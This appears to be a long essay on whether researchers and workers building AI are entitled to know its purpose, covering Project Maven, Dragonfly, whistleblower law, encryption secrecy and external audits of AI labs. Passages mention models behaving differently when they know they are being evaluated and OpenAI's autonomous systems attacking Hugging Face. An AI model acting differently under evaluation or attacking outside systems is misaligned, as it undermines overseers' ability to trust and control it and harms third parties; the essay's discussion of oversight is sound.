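The strongest reason to copy this approach is that researchers can answer a question about effects without relying on what the client says. The team that fixed the double counting of pedestrians went wrong because it wrote its safety assumptions for a transport department. If it had filled in a form with the question "Could this be used to find or follow a particular person?", the answer would have been "yes", whoever the client was. If somebody outside the firm had to read that answer before the work went ahead, the police unit would have needed to deceive that person too, or find another contractor.

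Stanford University has used a similar process for AI research since 2020. Researchers seeking certain grants from its AI institute must describe how their projects could harm society and what they would do about it. The university releases the money only after a panel of colleagues from different fields has reviewed the answers. In a survey after the first year, more than half of the researchers who replied said the process had influenced the design of their project. The responses are self-reported and come from academics who wanted a grant, but they show that a funder can ask about effects before AI research begins and still get researchers to cooperate.

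Critics of the comparison can point out that AI has no equivalent of the seven effects, which all describe ways a germ becomes harder to survive, treat or contain. AI systems can cause harm in many unrelated ways, and they may develop new abilities that the form doesn't list. Broad questions would also flag too much research. For example, a question about extracting data on people would send most of the computer-vision papers in Kalluri and colleagues' sample to the reviewers.

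Biology's rules limit the number of reviews with a second test, which requires that the harm to society be significant. The government's examples are more patients than hospitals can handle and lost trade in farm products. Like AI companies' capability thresholds, this test would leave out the pedestrian software, but a lower threshold would require reviewing a huge amount of harmless work. Lists don't solve this problem. American officials used a list of germs for more than ten years before abandoning it, and scientists now complain that the replacement is vague. Outcome-based review therefore seems to suit the same rare and very dangerous abilities as capability tests, because a reviewer can say fairly precisely what to look for.

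The reviewers also differ in their independence. Members of a university's biology committee can't judge work in which they have a conflict of interest, and they send their assessments of risky projects to a federal body that the university doesn't control. An AI company's reviewers usually work for the company whose product they are judging. Google's privacy team on Dragonfly clearly foresaw the danger but missed the meeting where it could have argued its case. A company could easily adopt the same questions, but without an outside body to receive the answers, it would be copying the part of the system that depends most on trust.

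American officials can enforce the biology rules at universities because universities need federal grants, but they can't do this at laboratories that take no federal money. The government "strongly encourages" those laboratories to follow similar procedures, and says it needs further legislation to stop all the research it considers dangerous. Private companies pay for most of the largest AI models, so threatening to withhold grants would have little effect on them. Future government contracts might give officials some influence, but in cases such as Project Maven, the government was the customer that wanted secrecy. A rule that AI workers report possible misuse to their funder would have required Google's engineers to report Maven to the Pentagon.

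AI projects also often lack a lead researcher who could sign for the whole project, because several companies share the work and may know little about each other's parts. Regulators could require whoever assembles the final system to sign, since that organisation sees the most. But if a customer with a cover story assembles the system itself, it would be signing its own form, as the Soviet military would have been.

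American rules on biology research mostly don't cover work done only on a computer. Researchers may use federal money to design a dangerous germ this way, provided no country or institution on the government's list of concerns is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes making the germ. The drug designers' search for toxic molecules would have fallen outside the rules for the same reason, and also because most of the molecules were not biological agents. The U.S. Government has promised to set up a group of officials to monitor AI in biology, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with a ban on funding.

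Waiting makes some sense for a design, because it can't infect anybody until a laboratory makes it, and reviewers get another chance at that point. But the client can use the pedestrian software to follow people as soon as it can match a passer-by with an earlier sighting, so a review would have to happen before the team hands over the code.

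## Do the people who build AI have a right to know what it is for?

People who build AI have a good claim to know what kind of use their work is meant for, because otherwise they can't decide whether to take part. Their claim to know the details is weaker, and knowing a project's purpose doesn't entitle them to decide whether a government should pursue it. Whistleblower laws protect some workers who report what they know, but they don't require employers to tell workers what their work is for.

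### From research subjects to researchers

Research subjects have the best-established right to know what research is for. In 1947, American judges trying Nazi doctors at Nuremberg wrote ten rules for experiments on human beings. The first requires that subjects know an experiment's purpose, methods and dangers before they agree to it. Informed participation applies the same principle to the people who do the research.

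Research subjects and engineers face different risks, so a rule for one group doesn't automatically fit the other. A patient in a drug trial might be poisoned, but an engineer who fixes a pedestrian counter isn't physically harmed if the police use it to follow people, although the people they follow might be. Insofar as informed consent exists to protect subjects from injury, it gives the engineer no right to know what the counter is for.

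Consent also matters because deceiving people into helping treats them as mere tools. Kant argued in 1785 that someone who borrows money on a false promise does this to the lender, who can't possibly agree to what is really going on. A client with a cover story does much the same to a team. The engineers agreed to help count pedestrians, but nobody asked them whether they would help follow people. This is true even if the police are using the software to find a kidnapped child, though the engineers might well forgive the lie.

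Kant's argument is weaker against compartmentalisation. An engineer who knows that a client is holding something back can still turn down the job, so the client hasn't bypassed the engineer's judgement to the same extent.

### Wiener, the anthropologists and UNESCO

Shortly after the Second World War, a research scientist at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for the government. The scientist said he was working on guided missiles. Wiener refused, arguing in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947) that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act".

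Wiener could refuse on these grounds because the scientist had told him about the missiles. If the letter had mentioned only airliners, he might have sent the paper. His refusal was largely symbolic, and he admitted that the company could get the paper from the government.

He also objected to wartime rules that had kept scientists from talking to others on related projects, or even on the same one. If these rules continued in peacetime, he wrote, they would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist". He planned to withhold any future work that militarists could use to do damage, so he wasn't asking for all science to be open. But he said he would not accept censorship in which he took no part, which is easier for a professor with a secure job to insist on than for an employee.

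Anthropologists turned similar worries into rules after Project Camelot, a US Army study of the causes of internal warfare. The Defense Department canceled it in 1965 because of protests over its work in Chile, where many unrelated research projects also had to stop. Hill notes in *The Committee on Ethics* that some later writers think critics greatly exaggerated the charge of secret research. Still, many anthropologists feared that they or their colleagues were spying for the government, perhaps without knowing it.

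The American Anthropological Association adopted a statement on ethics in 1967 and a fuller set of principles in 1971, both of which appear in its *Past AAA Statements on Ethics*. Under the principles, anthropologists must explain the aims of their research as well as they can to the people they study. They must also require sponsors to disclose the source of the money, the aims of the institution and the project, and what will happen to the results. Before agreeing to anything, anthropologists should consider the sponsor's purposes in light of its past behaviour.

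These duties are connected, because an anthropologist who doesn't know what the sponsor wants can't honestly explain it to a villager. Researchers therefore have a right to know partly because their subjects do. The same is true of some AI data work. The people in Egypt who earned $50 for imitating security-camera footage were both the workers and the people in the data, and a recruiter who didn't know what the data was for couldn't have obtained their informed consent.

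The anthropologists had trouble enforcing their rules. In 1970, stolen documents seemed to show that some of them had helped counter-insurgency programmes in Thailand, knowingly or not. The accused denied doing secret research, and many appear to have known about the programmes and hoped to make them less harmful. A committee led by Margaret Mead read 6,000 pages and cleared the accused, but the association's members overwhelmingly rejected its report as a whitewash. Hill points out that the association doesn't license anthropologists and has little power to punish them. The only definite punishment he knew of was in 1919, when the association censured Franz Boas for publicly alleging that some anthropologists were spying for the United States.

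UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which its member states adopted in November 2017, comes closest to a general right to know. It covers researchers in companies and universities, as well as technicians, support staff and students. It says they should be able to help define the aims of the programmes they work on, which they can hardly do if a sponsor hides those aims. They also have the right to withdraw on grounds of conscience, and to speak about their concerns, if a project undermines human rights or is "dual use". Employers should protect them from retaliation and define any exceptions "as explicitly and narrowly as possible".

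Taken literally, this recommendation would let almost any AI researcher withdraw, because almost all AI is dual use. But it is addressed to governments, which are only supposed to urge private employers to follow it. A researcher can quote it to a manager but probably can't enforce it in court. The same document more practically suggests teaching young scientists to find the ethical questions in problems that at first seem purely technical, which might help a student who has only ever heard people called "objects".

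In its code of ethics, ACM (2018), an international society for computing professionals, expects members to consider how their systems could affect people and to report signs of danger. It also expects them to keep information confidential unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law or the code. Members can't do much of this without knowing what a system will be used for, yet the code doesn't explicitly give them a right to be told. An engineer behind Clarifai's covered doors could have a duty to assess the work's effects but no way to do so.

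### Conscience, responsibility and a check on power

The simplest argument for a right to know is that people can't refuse to do something if they don't know they are doing it. Krystal Kauffman labelled cranes and whales for years, then stopped soon after her tasks changed to border crossings. If her client had kept sending wildlife pictures while using her labels to find migrants, her objection to that work would have made no difference.

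People also care about what they have helped to do, even if nobody blames them. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels a kind of regret that bystanders don't, because he was the one driving. Unlike the driver, Ismail, who transcribed Somali audio in a refugee camp, doesn't know what he contributed to, and he has no way of finding out whether he helped an army.

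Not everyone who builds AI wants to know what it is for. The technical lead who was glad to have managers between him and his firm's defence customers would presumably waive this right if offered it. If the right rests only on the arguments from conscience and regret, he would be free to do so.

But informed staff also provide a check on their employer, as Google's privacy staff did when they stopped the Dragonfly engineers from using Chinese search data. This protects people outside the company, and a worker who would rather not know can't waive that protection for them. Not everyone necessarily needs to know, since a few well-placed reviewers might be enough. But Dragonfly's reviewers achieved little until the project became public, so it helps if somebody outside the official process knows too.

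### Agreeing not to know

Workers can agree in advance not to be told what their work is for. American research ethics rules allow something similar, exempting some brief, harmless experiments on adults from full ethics review even if the researchers mislead the subjects about the purpose, provided the subjects have agreed beforehand that this may happen. People who join an intelligence agency also make this kind of agreement. They know who their employer is, roughly what it does and which country it serves, and they accept that they won't hear about most of its operations.

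An agreement like this means more if the worker knows the range of possible purposes and can afford to refuse. The intelligence officer meets the first condition and usually the second. A worker on a data-labelling platform may not know the client or the industry. Workers in a refugee camp like Ismail's may also have few other ways to earn money. Pressing "accept" is therefore poor evidence that a worker is willing to help with any purpose. The exemption also covers experiments that mislead people only if the experiments are harmless, and military targeting causes harm.

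A second reply is that elected governments sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Telling a thousand employees in several countries about an operation comes close to publishing it. This is a strong reason to withhold details of the operation, but often a weaker reason to hide the kind of use. An engineer who knows that a model may help to select military targets can decide whether to work on it without knowing where the targets are. But sometimes the kind of use is itself the secret, as it was in the Manhattan Project.

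Critics also object that nobody elected the engineers. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon, in its dispute with Anthropic, argued that companies should not dictate how the military uses their products in wartime. If that is right about companies, it is even more clearly right about a few hundred of their employees. But a right to know, or even to refuse, gives engineers much less power than a right to decide, since one engineer who quits hardly affects government policy.

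The difference gets smaller if enough people with rare skills refuse together, since they may be able to stop a project. But they are still only withholding their own work, and the government can look for somebody else. Google's employees effectively vetoed their company's part in Maven, but Palantir took over the work for the Pentagon when Google let its contract expire in March 2019.

### When ignorance is a fault

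"I didn't know" is a poor excuse for somebody who could easily have found out. In her 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance*, the philosopher Holly Smith gives the example of a doctor who damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor didn't know the danger, but would have learned of it by reading a recent medical journal. Smith places the fault in the earlier failure to read the journal, which she calls a "benighting act".

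American courts have a stricter test for what they call wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a person must both believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

The technical lead with defence customers would probably pass the court's test, because he only enjoyed an arrangement his managers had made. He does less well on Smith's test, because he had reason to ask about the customers and could easily have done so. Kauffman does well on both tests, because she looked up her client once she had reason to be suspicious.

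Another philosopher, Gideon Rosen, is more sceptical about blame. He argues that people are culpable for what they do in ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they did while knowing it was wrong, and that we can rarely be confident that it does. The drug designers who had never thought about chemical weapons fit his view quite well. Since their training had never raised the question, it seems fairer to criticise their field than to blame them individually.

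People who know they haven't been told everything, like the engineer who writes only the similarity score, have less of an excuse. They can still ask what this sort of client usually wants, as the anthropologists' rules recommend. If half the plausible uses are terrible, taking the job puts other people's safety at risk.

How much effort people should make to learn a project's purpose depends on the clues, the possible harm and the risk of asking. A senior engineer can ask a director at lunch, but a data worker who asks may lose the account and probably won't get an answer. If a client has prepared a convincing cover story, the client deserves most of the blame for what the team failed to foresee.

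### What Google's staff asked for

Google's employees have made several different demands that are easy to confuse. In 2018, roughly 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to cancel its Project Maven contract and promise never to build technology for war, and at least 12 resigned. The signers already knew about the project and wanted to set company policy.

In August 2018, after the press revealed Dragonfly, about 1,400 employees signed a letter that came much closer to asking for informed participation. They wrote that "Google employees need to know what we're building" and that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work. They asked for enough openness to let each person choose, and for ordinary employees to take part in ethics reviews.

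The Maven protesters won more than most. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but it removed those pledges in February 2025. A policy that management can rewrite protects employees only while management agrees with it, and people who had joined Google because of the principles had no say in the change.

In April 2026, Google employees wrote to the company's chief executive asking that it refuse all classified work. Over 600 people eventually signed the letter, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to The Next Web, and a third asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. Google signed the agreement anyway. The letter had far fewer signatures than the one in 2018, although the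 company was about twice the size, and the Pentagon had become a much more valuable customer.

One signatory was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London. She told Bloomberg that the company had mainly responded to employees' worries by encouraging them to trust its leaders to sign good contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after the deal was announced, using up her sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. A Google director had already left over the Pentagon contracts in June, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026).

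Liguori's case raises the question of how much a right to know should cover. She worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, and neither Breese nor Biddle suggests that anyone misled her about that project. She objected to the company's other work, particularly Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israeli public bodies. Google has said this work isn't directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Materials leaked in 2022 showed that Google's tools for detecting faces and tracking objects were available to Israel's defence ministry.

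She told Breese that she knew "nothing" about Nimbus when she joined in May 2023. The contract had been public for two years, so a search would have found it, though some of its terms came out only later. A right to know the purpose of her own work would not have helped her. But an employee's own work is hard to separate from the company's contracts when the company sells general-purpose models, because an improvement meant for a power company may also reach an army.

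Liguori says she then found it hard to discuss the contract with colleagues. A senior manager refused to put it on the agenda of a team meeting. She posted news articles in internal channels instead, and she says posts containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against aggressive language. Employees who learn from the newspapers what their company does still need somewhere to discuss it if they are to act as a check on it.

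After DeepMind staff protested against a lifelong ban on disparaging the company, Google agreed to ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November 2026, an executive also told UK staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who criticised it after leaving. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reports that the union Prospect has won the right to speak to Google's UK staff. These are real gains, but none of them requires Google to tell anyone what a model is for.

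### What the law protects

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the law had offered him little help.

Their article is advocacy, but it clearly describes the gaps in whistleblower protection. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Government employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken the law. Private-sector workers mostly get protection only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. An engineer at an AI company who reported a legal military deployment as dangerous might therefore have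 no protection.

California's AI law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers who report some dangers that aren't yet illegal, but only catastrophic ones, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An engineer who discovered the real purpose of the pedestrian counter would meet neither condition.

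A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI employees. In June 2026, two senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and included contractors. Including contractors matters because many of the people who know least about a project, such as data workers, don't work directly for the company that runs it. Neither the bill nor the amendment had become law by August.

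British law is broader in one respect, because the Employment Rights Act 1996 lets workers report a danger to anyone's health or safety, and a contract can't override that right. But the Act doesn't protect all criticism, so an engineer who objects to a contract only because they think it is immoral may still have to rely on Google's promise not to enforce its clause. In the EU, whistleblower protection now covers breaches of the AI Act, but that Act excludes purely military systems, so supplying one can't breach it.

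All of these laws work best for workers who know enough to describe the specific danger they want to report. The engineer who wrote the similarity score could tell a regulator only that an unnamed client wanted an accurate one. Compartmentalisation therefore weakens whistleblower protection even when nobody threatens or punishes a whistleblower.

### When the workers are AI agents

Companies increasingly give this kind of work to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a code editor. An agent could fix the double counting in the pedestrian software by itself. It would know about the client only from its instructions and the files it could open, so it would miss clues an employee might see around the office, such as the sign saying "Chamber of secrets". AI companies have reported cases of people misleading models about the purpose of a task and using the results to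 do harm.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the company's models should think and behave, acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify who is giving it instructions. It tells Claude to generally follow a business customer's unusual instruction if there could plausibly be a legitimate reason for it, even an unstated one. The more harm the instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the customer gets.

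Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send a given request and choose the best response across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result. This approach is similar to analysing hazards for an unknown use, and it has the same weakness with ordinary requests, such as matching pictures of the same pedestrian.

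People who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers, officials and employees to cooperate, and some of those people could refuse. Anthropic worries that AI could remove this check by replacing those workers. It wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks.

However, Claude can't replace human workers in every respect. Anthropic wants it to raise concerns or decline to help, but for now not to report misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because its judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no system for handling such reports. This is a reasonable precaution against false alarms, but the public learned about Maven and Dragonfly because employees talked to reporters, which an agent following this rule would not have done. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access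 models, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

Agents may also be easier to deceive as a group. A hundred copies of the same model are likely to find the same cover story convincing, while a hundred engineers might include someone who once worked for the police and notices something odd. A client could also split a task among the copies, as managers do with people, without worrying that they will discuss their parts after work.

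AI agents leave records, so an auditor could in principle read every instruction a client gave them, which is impossible with office conversations. But a customer running a model on its own classified network would keep those records itself.

Even if the agents behave perfectly, fewer people need to know about a project that uses them. Google briefed a few hundred employees on Dragonfly, and some of them talked. If agents had written most of the code, Google might have needed to brief only a dozen.

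## When is secrecy about purpose justified, and what can limit its cost?

Some clients and employers have good reasons to keep secrets from the researchers who work for them. The reasons are strongest when the secret would help someone do harm, as a method for breaking encryption would. They are weaker for withholding a client's name, and weakest for lying about how the work will be used, because a lie keeps the researchers from noticing that they are missing information. Several remedies can make secrecy less dangerous without ending it, but most need the cooperation of whoever is keeping the secret.

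### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the encryption used on the internet. The flaws don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the labs have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

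Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, judge such a decision by asking how much disclosure would help attackers, who might have found the same thing themselves or be unable to use it, and how much it would help defenders, who need a fix that works and a way to spread it. Disclosing an ordinary software flaw often favours the defenders, because programmers can write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. Broken encryption can also be fixed, but the fix spreads slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to move their own systems to the new standards, and they still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Until other organisations have moved too, anyone who learned the method could use it against them, so the case for withholding it is strong.

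How long that case holds depends on how soon someone else finds the weaknesses. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. VandeHei is less sure that all three did. One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese laboratory looked for the same weaknesses 90 days later, it might find them before most of the internet had switched. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans couldn't.

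His objection weakens the case for a pause more than the case for secrecy. A pause also keeps defenders from learning about other weaknesses. Withholding the method still keeps it from criminals who could use it but could never have discovered it themselves, and Shevlane and Dafoe think people with this middle level of ability gain the most from publication.

So far, the researchers have known the purpose of this work, which was to test what their models could do to encryption. That could change, because the NSA is considering whether to require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. According to one of Reuters' sources, some cryptographers who aren't American might then lose access to their own results. They could go on publishing mathematics without knowing what the government had done with it.

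### Project "tents" at OpenAI

OpenAI limits which employees may know about a project, mainly to stop rivals and spies from copying its work. The details come from a Financial Times report that other outlets summarised in 2025. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model in 2024, under the codename "Strawberry", only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes this practice, called "tenting", as walling off code, data and conversations between teams.

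A new way to train a model can be worth billions of dollars, and a single employee can remember all of it, so it makes sense to limit how many employees know it. But this doesn't prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, because a rival can collect those answers as an ordinary customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* links OpenAI's stricter rules to accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models this way. DeepSeek did not comment.

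Tenting also differs from the cases in which workers didn't know what they were building. People inside the Strawberry tent knew they were making a reasoning model, and most people outside it weren't working on one. Tenting is harder to apply to people who are partly involved, such as an engineer who maintains shared testing software, or a safety researcher who has seen a similar model go wrong. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, and that rule doesn't allow for someone who needs only a few facts. Maginative reports that OpenAI later refined its approach. None of these accounts describes a safety problem that tenting caused.

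Ordinary commercial secrets deserve some protection too. Google stopped using Scale AI because Meta could have learned Google's plans from the labelling instructions. But a company's lead over its rivals matters less than the safety of the people its product affects. This reason for secrecy also usually ends when the product goes on sale.

### Tests that work only if people don't know

Some studies can't produce useful results if the participants know the purpose. Suppose a company wants to measure whether a chatbot can talk people into a false belief. If it told the participants, they would be on their guard, and the company would learn little about how the chatbot affects unsuspecting users. AI models can spoil a test in a similar way. Apollo Research, which checks whether models scheme against their developers, mentions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its work with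 OpenAI showed models behaving differently when they knew they were being evaluated.

This is a very good reason to withhold a purpose, but it applies to few people and for a short time. The participants can agree beforehand to being misled, the organisers can explain everything afterwards, and nobody outside the test relies on what the participants do. It gives a company no reason to mislead the engineers who build the chatbot, because their ignorance wouldn't make the measurement more accurate.

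### A finding, a client and a lie

People who defend secrecy often justify one kind with reasons that apply to another. A cryptographic method is dangerous to publish because a reader could use it, but that reason hardly ever applies to a client's name. Knowing that a contractor works for the police doesn't help anyone break into a system.

The better argument for hiding a client's identity is that it protects against espionage. If a foreign intelligence service knows which small firm works for the air force, it can try to bribe the firm's staff. But the client can usually deal with this risk by withholding its name but saying what kind of organisation it is, such as an army or a shop. The engineers can then think about likely uses and decide whether they want the job.

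Whether secrecy is justified also depends on who isn't told. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the legal scholar Peter Swire's point that armies don't publish the location of their land mines, partly because they have little to learn from outsiders. A client, by contrast, has a lot to learn from the engineers who build its software, because they are the people best placed to find a hazard. Telling six engineers is also much less risky than telling the world.

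The best argument for lying is that silence can give a secret away. A contractor who hears "we can't tell you who this is for" will probably suspect a government, and so will a spy who talks to the contractor. The Soviet cover stories worked well because they left nothing obviously unexplained. But it is useful for engineers to know that something is being withheld. If the police unit had refused to say why it wanted a pedestrian counter, the team might have written its assumptions of use with a bad client in mind.

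A client that lies about a use therefore becomes solely responsible for finding the hazards that depend on that use. It needs someone competent who knows the real use and is willing to look for those hazards. Most clients with a cover story would struggle to show they had such a person, and a client like the police unit might not want one.

### A reviewer who sees everything

One remedy is to keep the secret from most people but clear a few independent reviewers to see the whole project. They could spot a danger that people who each see only one part might miss, like the danger from the boxes on either side of a wall at Oak Ridge.

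The United States has tried this with nuclear weapons. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at the country's roughly 100 defence nuclear facilities. The Board analyses risks and makes recommendations to the Department of Energy, which owns the facilities. The department can reject the recommendations, but the law requires it to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information.

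In a July 2026 letter to Congress, DNFSB (2026) says that the department cooperated fully for most of the past three decades. It also gives the example of workers at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, who had complained about the quality checks on components that keep nuclear explosives safe. The Board investigated and, in October 2025, identified 19 ways to improve safety. The workers could take a secret problem to somebody outside their own organisation without telling a newspaper.

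Access has since become much worse. DNFSB (2025) reported no refusals for the first half of 2025. In January 2026, DNFSB (2026) described long delays. The Board's staff had spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada. While they waited, officials conditionally approved an exemption from fire-safety and other requirements, although their own experts had concluded that it was not technically justifiable. By July, the department had explicitly refused eight requests, including one for weekly reports from Y-12, the nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge. The Board had been unable to review the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current.

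Officials justified the eight refusals by saying that documents were for internal use or "pre-decisional", or that meetings went beyond the Board's job. None of the reasons given was that the Board couldn't be trusted with secrets. The Board's experience suggests that outsiders can oversee secret work for decades, but that clearance doesn't help them much if the people they oversee stop inviting them. The Board also had weaknesses. GAO notes that assessments in 2018 found management problems and a dysfunctional culture, and the Board's letterhead listed two members in July 2025 but only one a year later.

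A similar reviewer for AI would need a broader mandate. The Board looks for accident risks at weapons plants and doesn't consider whether anyone should have the weapons. An AI reviewer with the same limits could confirm that the pedestrian software was reliable and secure without examining whom it was being used to follow.

The NSA already does something like this for AI models. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The agency has the expertise and can handle the secrets. But it also breaks codes, and the proposed rules would let it see significant code-breaking results first. It might prefer to use a weakness rather than have everyone fix it. In this case it warned the public on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. But because the reviews are secret, outsiders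 can't check whether it usually warns the public.

Companies can appoint their own reviewers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but the company calls that an aspiration. Another OpenAI document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, groups safeguards by stage and places protection against misuse in the stage where a model is released to outsiders. A reviewer who follows these stages may not think about a customer's purpose until the model is nearly finished.

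### Telling workers what matters for safety

A client could tell the builders the facts that affect safety without saying who it is. Someone who understands both the use and the engineering would have to choose those facts. For the pedestrian counter, one sentence might be enough: "Somebody may be stopped in the street because of a match, so wrongly merging two people is much worse than counting one person twice." That would have led the team to choose strict matching, which gives 20 false alerts a day instead of 200 in the invented figures used earlier.

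The encryption warning works the same way on a much larger scale. The government and the companies told everyone that some cryptography was weaker than believed and which standards to adopt, but not how to attack the old ones. Defenders could act without knowing the method, and according to Geo News, Google and the Mozilla software community responded by speeding up their move to stronger encryption. It is too early to say how much the warning also helped attackers, who now know there is a weakness to find.

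This remedy fails if the person choosing the facts doesn't know which ones matter, as happened with the uranium at Oak Ridge. Letting the builders ask questions would help, especially if somebody recorded the ones the client refused to answer. Some facts will also reveal the purpose. For example, an engineer who reads about people being stopped in the street will probably think of the police. If the client can't accept that, it should find builders it is willing to tell.

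### Written limits on use

A contract can state the kinds of use it allows and require the client to give notice before adding another. The supplier and client would run this themselves. It would be most useful with an honest client whose plans change, such as a real transport department that later decides to share its cameras with the police. After receiving notice, the engineers could repeat their hazard analysis for the new use.

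The supplier must be able to enforce the limits and check whether the client follows them. Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon seems weak on both counts, since experts doubt that its limits are binding and Google can't see what happens on an air-gapped network.

A written agreement can fail even when a legislature has asked for it, as happened with the nuclear safety board. In 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order restricting the board's access, and GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that some of the restrictions had no basis in law. The department replaced the order, and Congress told the two agencies to put their relationship in writing, which they did in 2022. Four years later, the department withdrew access that the agreement covered, and at the Nevada site it stopped sending some safety reports without telling the board. The board could only write letters, first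 to the department and then to Congress. A contract that lets the supplier switch off the software or end its support would give the client a better reason to keep its word.

### A right to withdraw

An employer could also let people leave a project without losing pay, promotion or their job. This would let workers act on their conscience, but it would reveal hazards only indirectly, for example when five engineers request transfers in the same month and their manager asks why.

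Clarifai said that it regularly let staff switch projects. Data workers would need a different version of this right, in which a platform pays them for finished tasks and doesn't lower their rating when they stop. Otherwise the right would be of little use to somebody like Ismail, who was transcribing audio in a refugee camp.

The right to leave a project depends on the client disclosing at least the kind of use it intends. The right may also make a project less safe, because the engineers who worry most about misuse are likely to leave first and their replacements may ask fewer questions. A company could reduce that risk by asking people why they are leaving and passing the answers to a reviewer who isn't their manager.

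### Outside auditors

In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) made a good argument for such access. Outsiders usually tested a model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo also pointed out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

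On 16 November the company announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in detail:

- Its staff get six weeks, from early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.
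- OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.
- An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not "employee-like". Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and can also publicly explain the limits it works under. These rights are valuable because they at least let readers of a censored report learn that it was censored.

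Critics wanted the program to go further. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of audit, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily but agreed that it fell short of Altman's promise.

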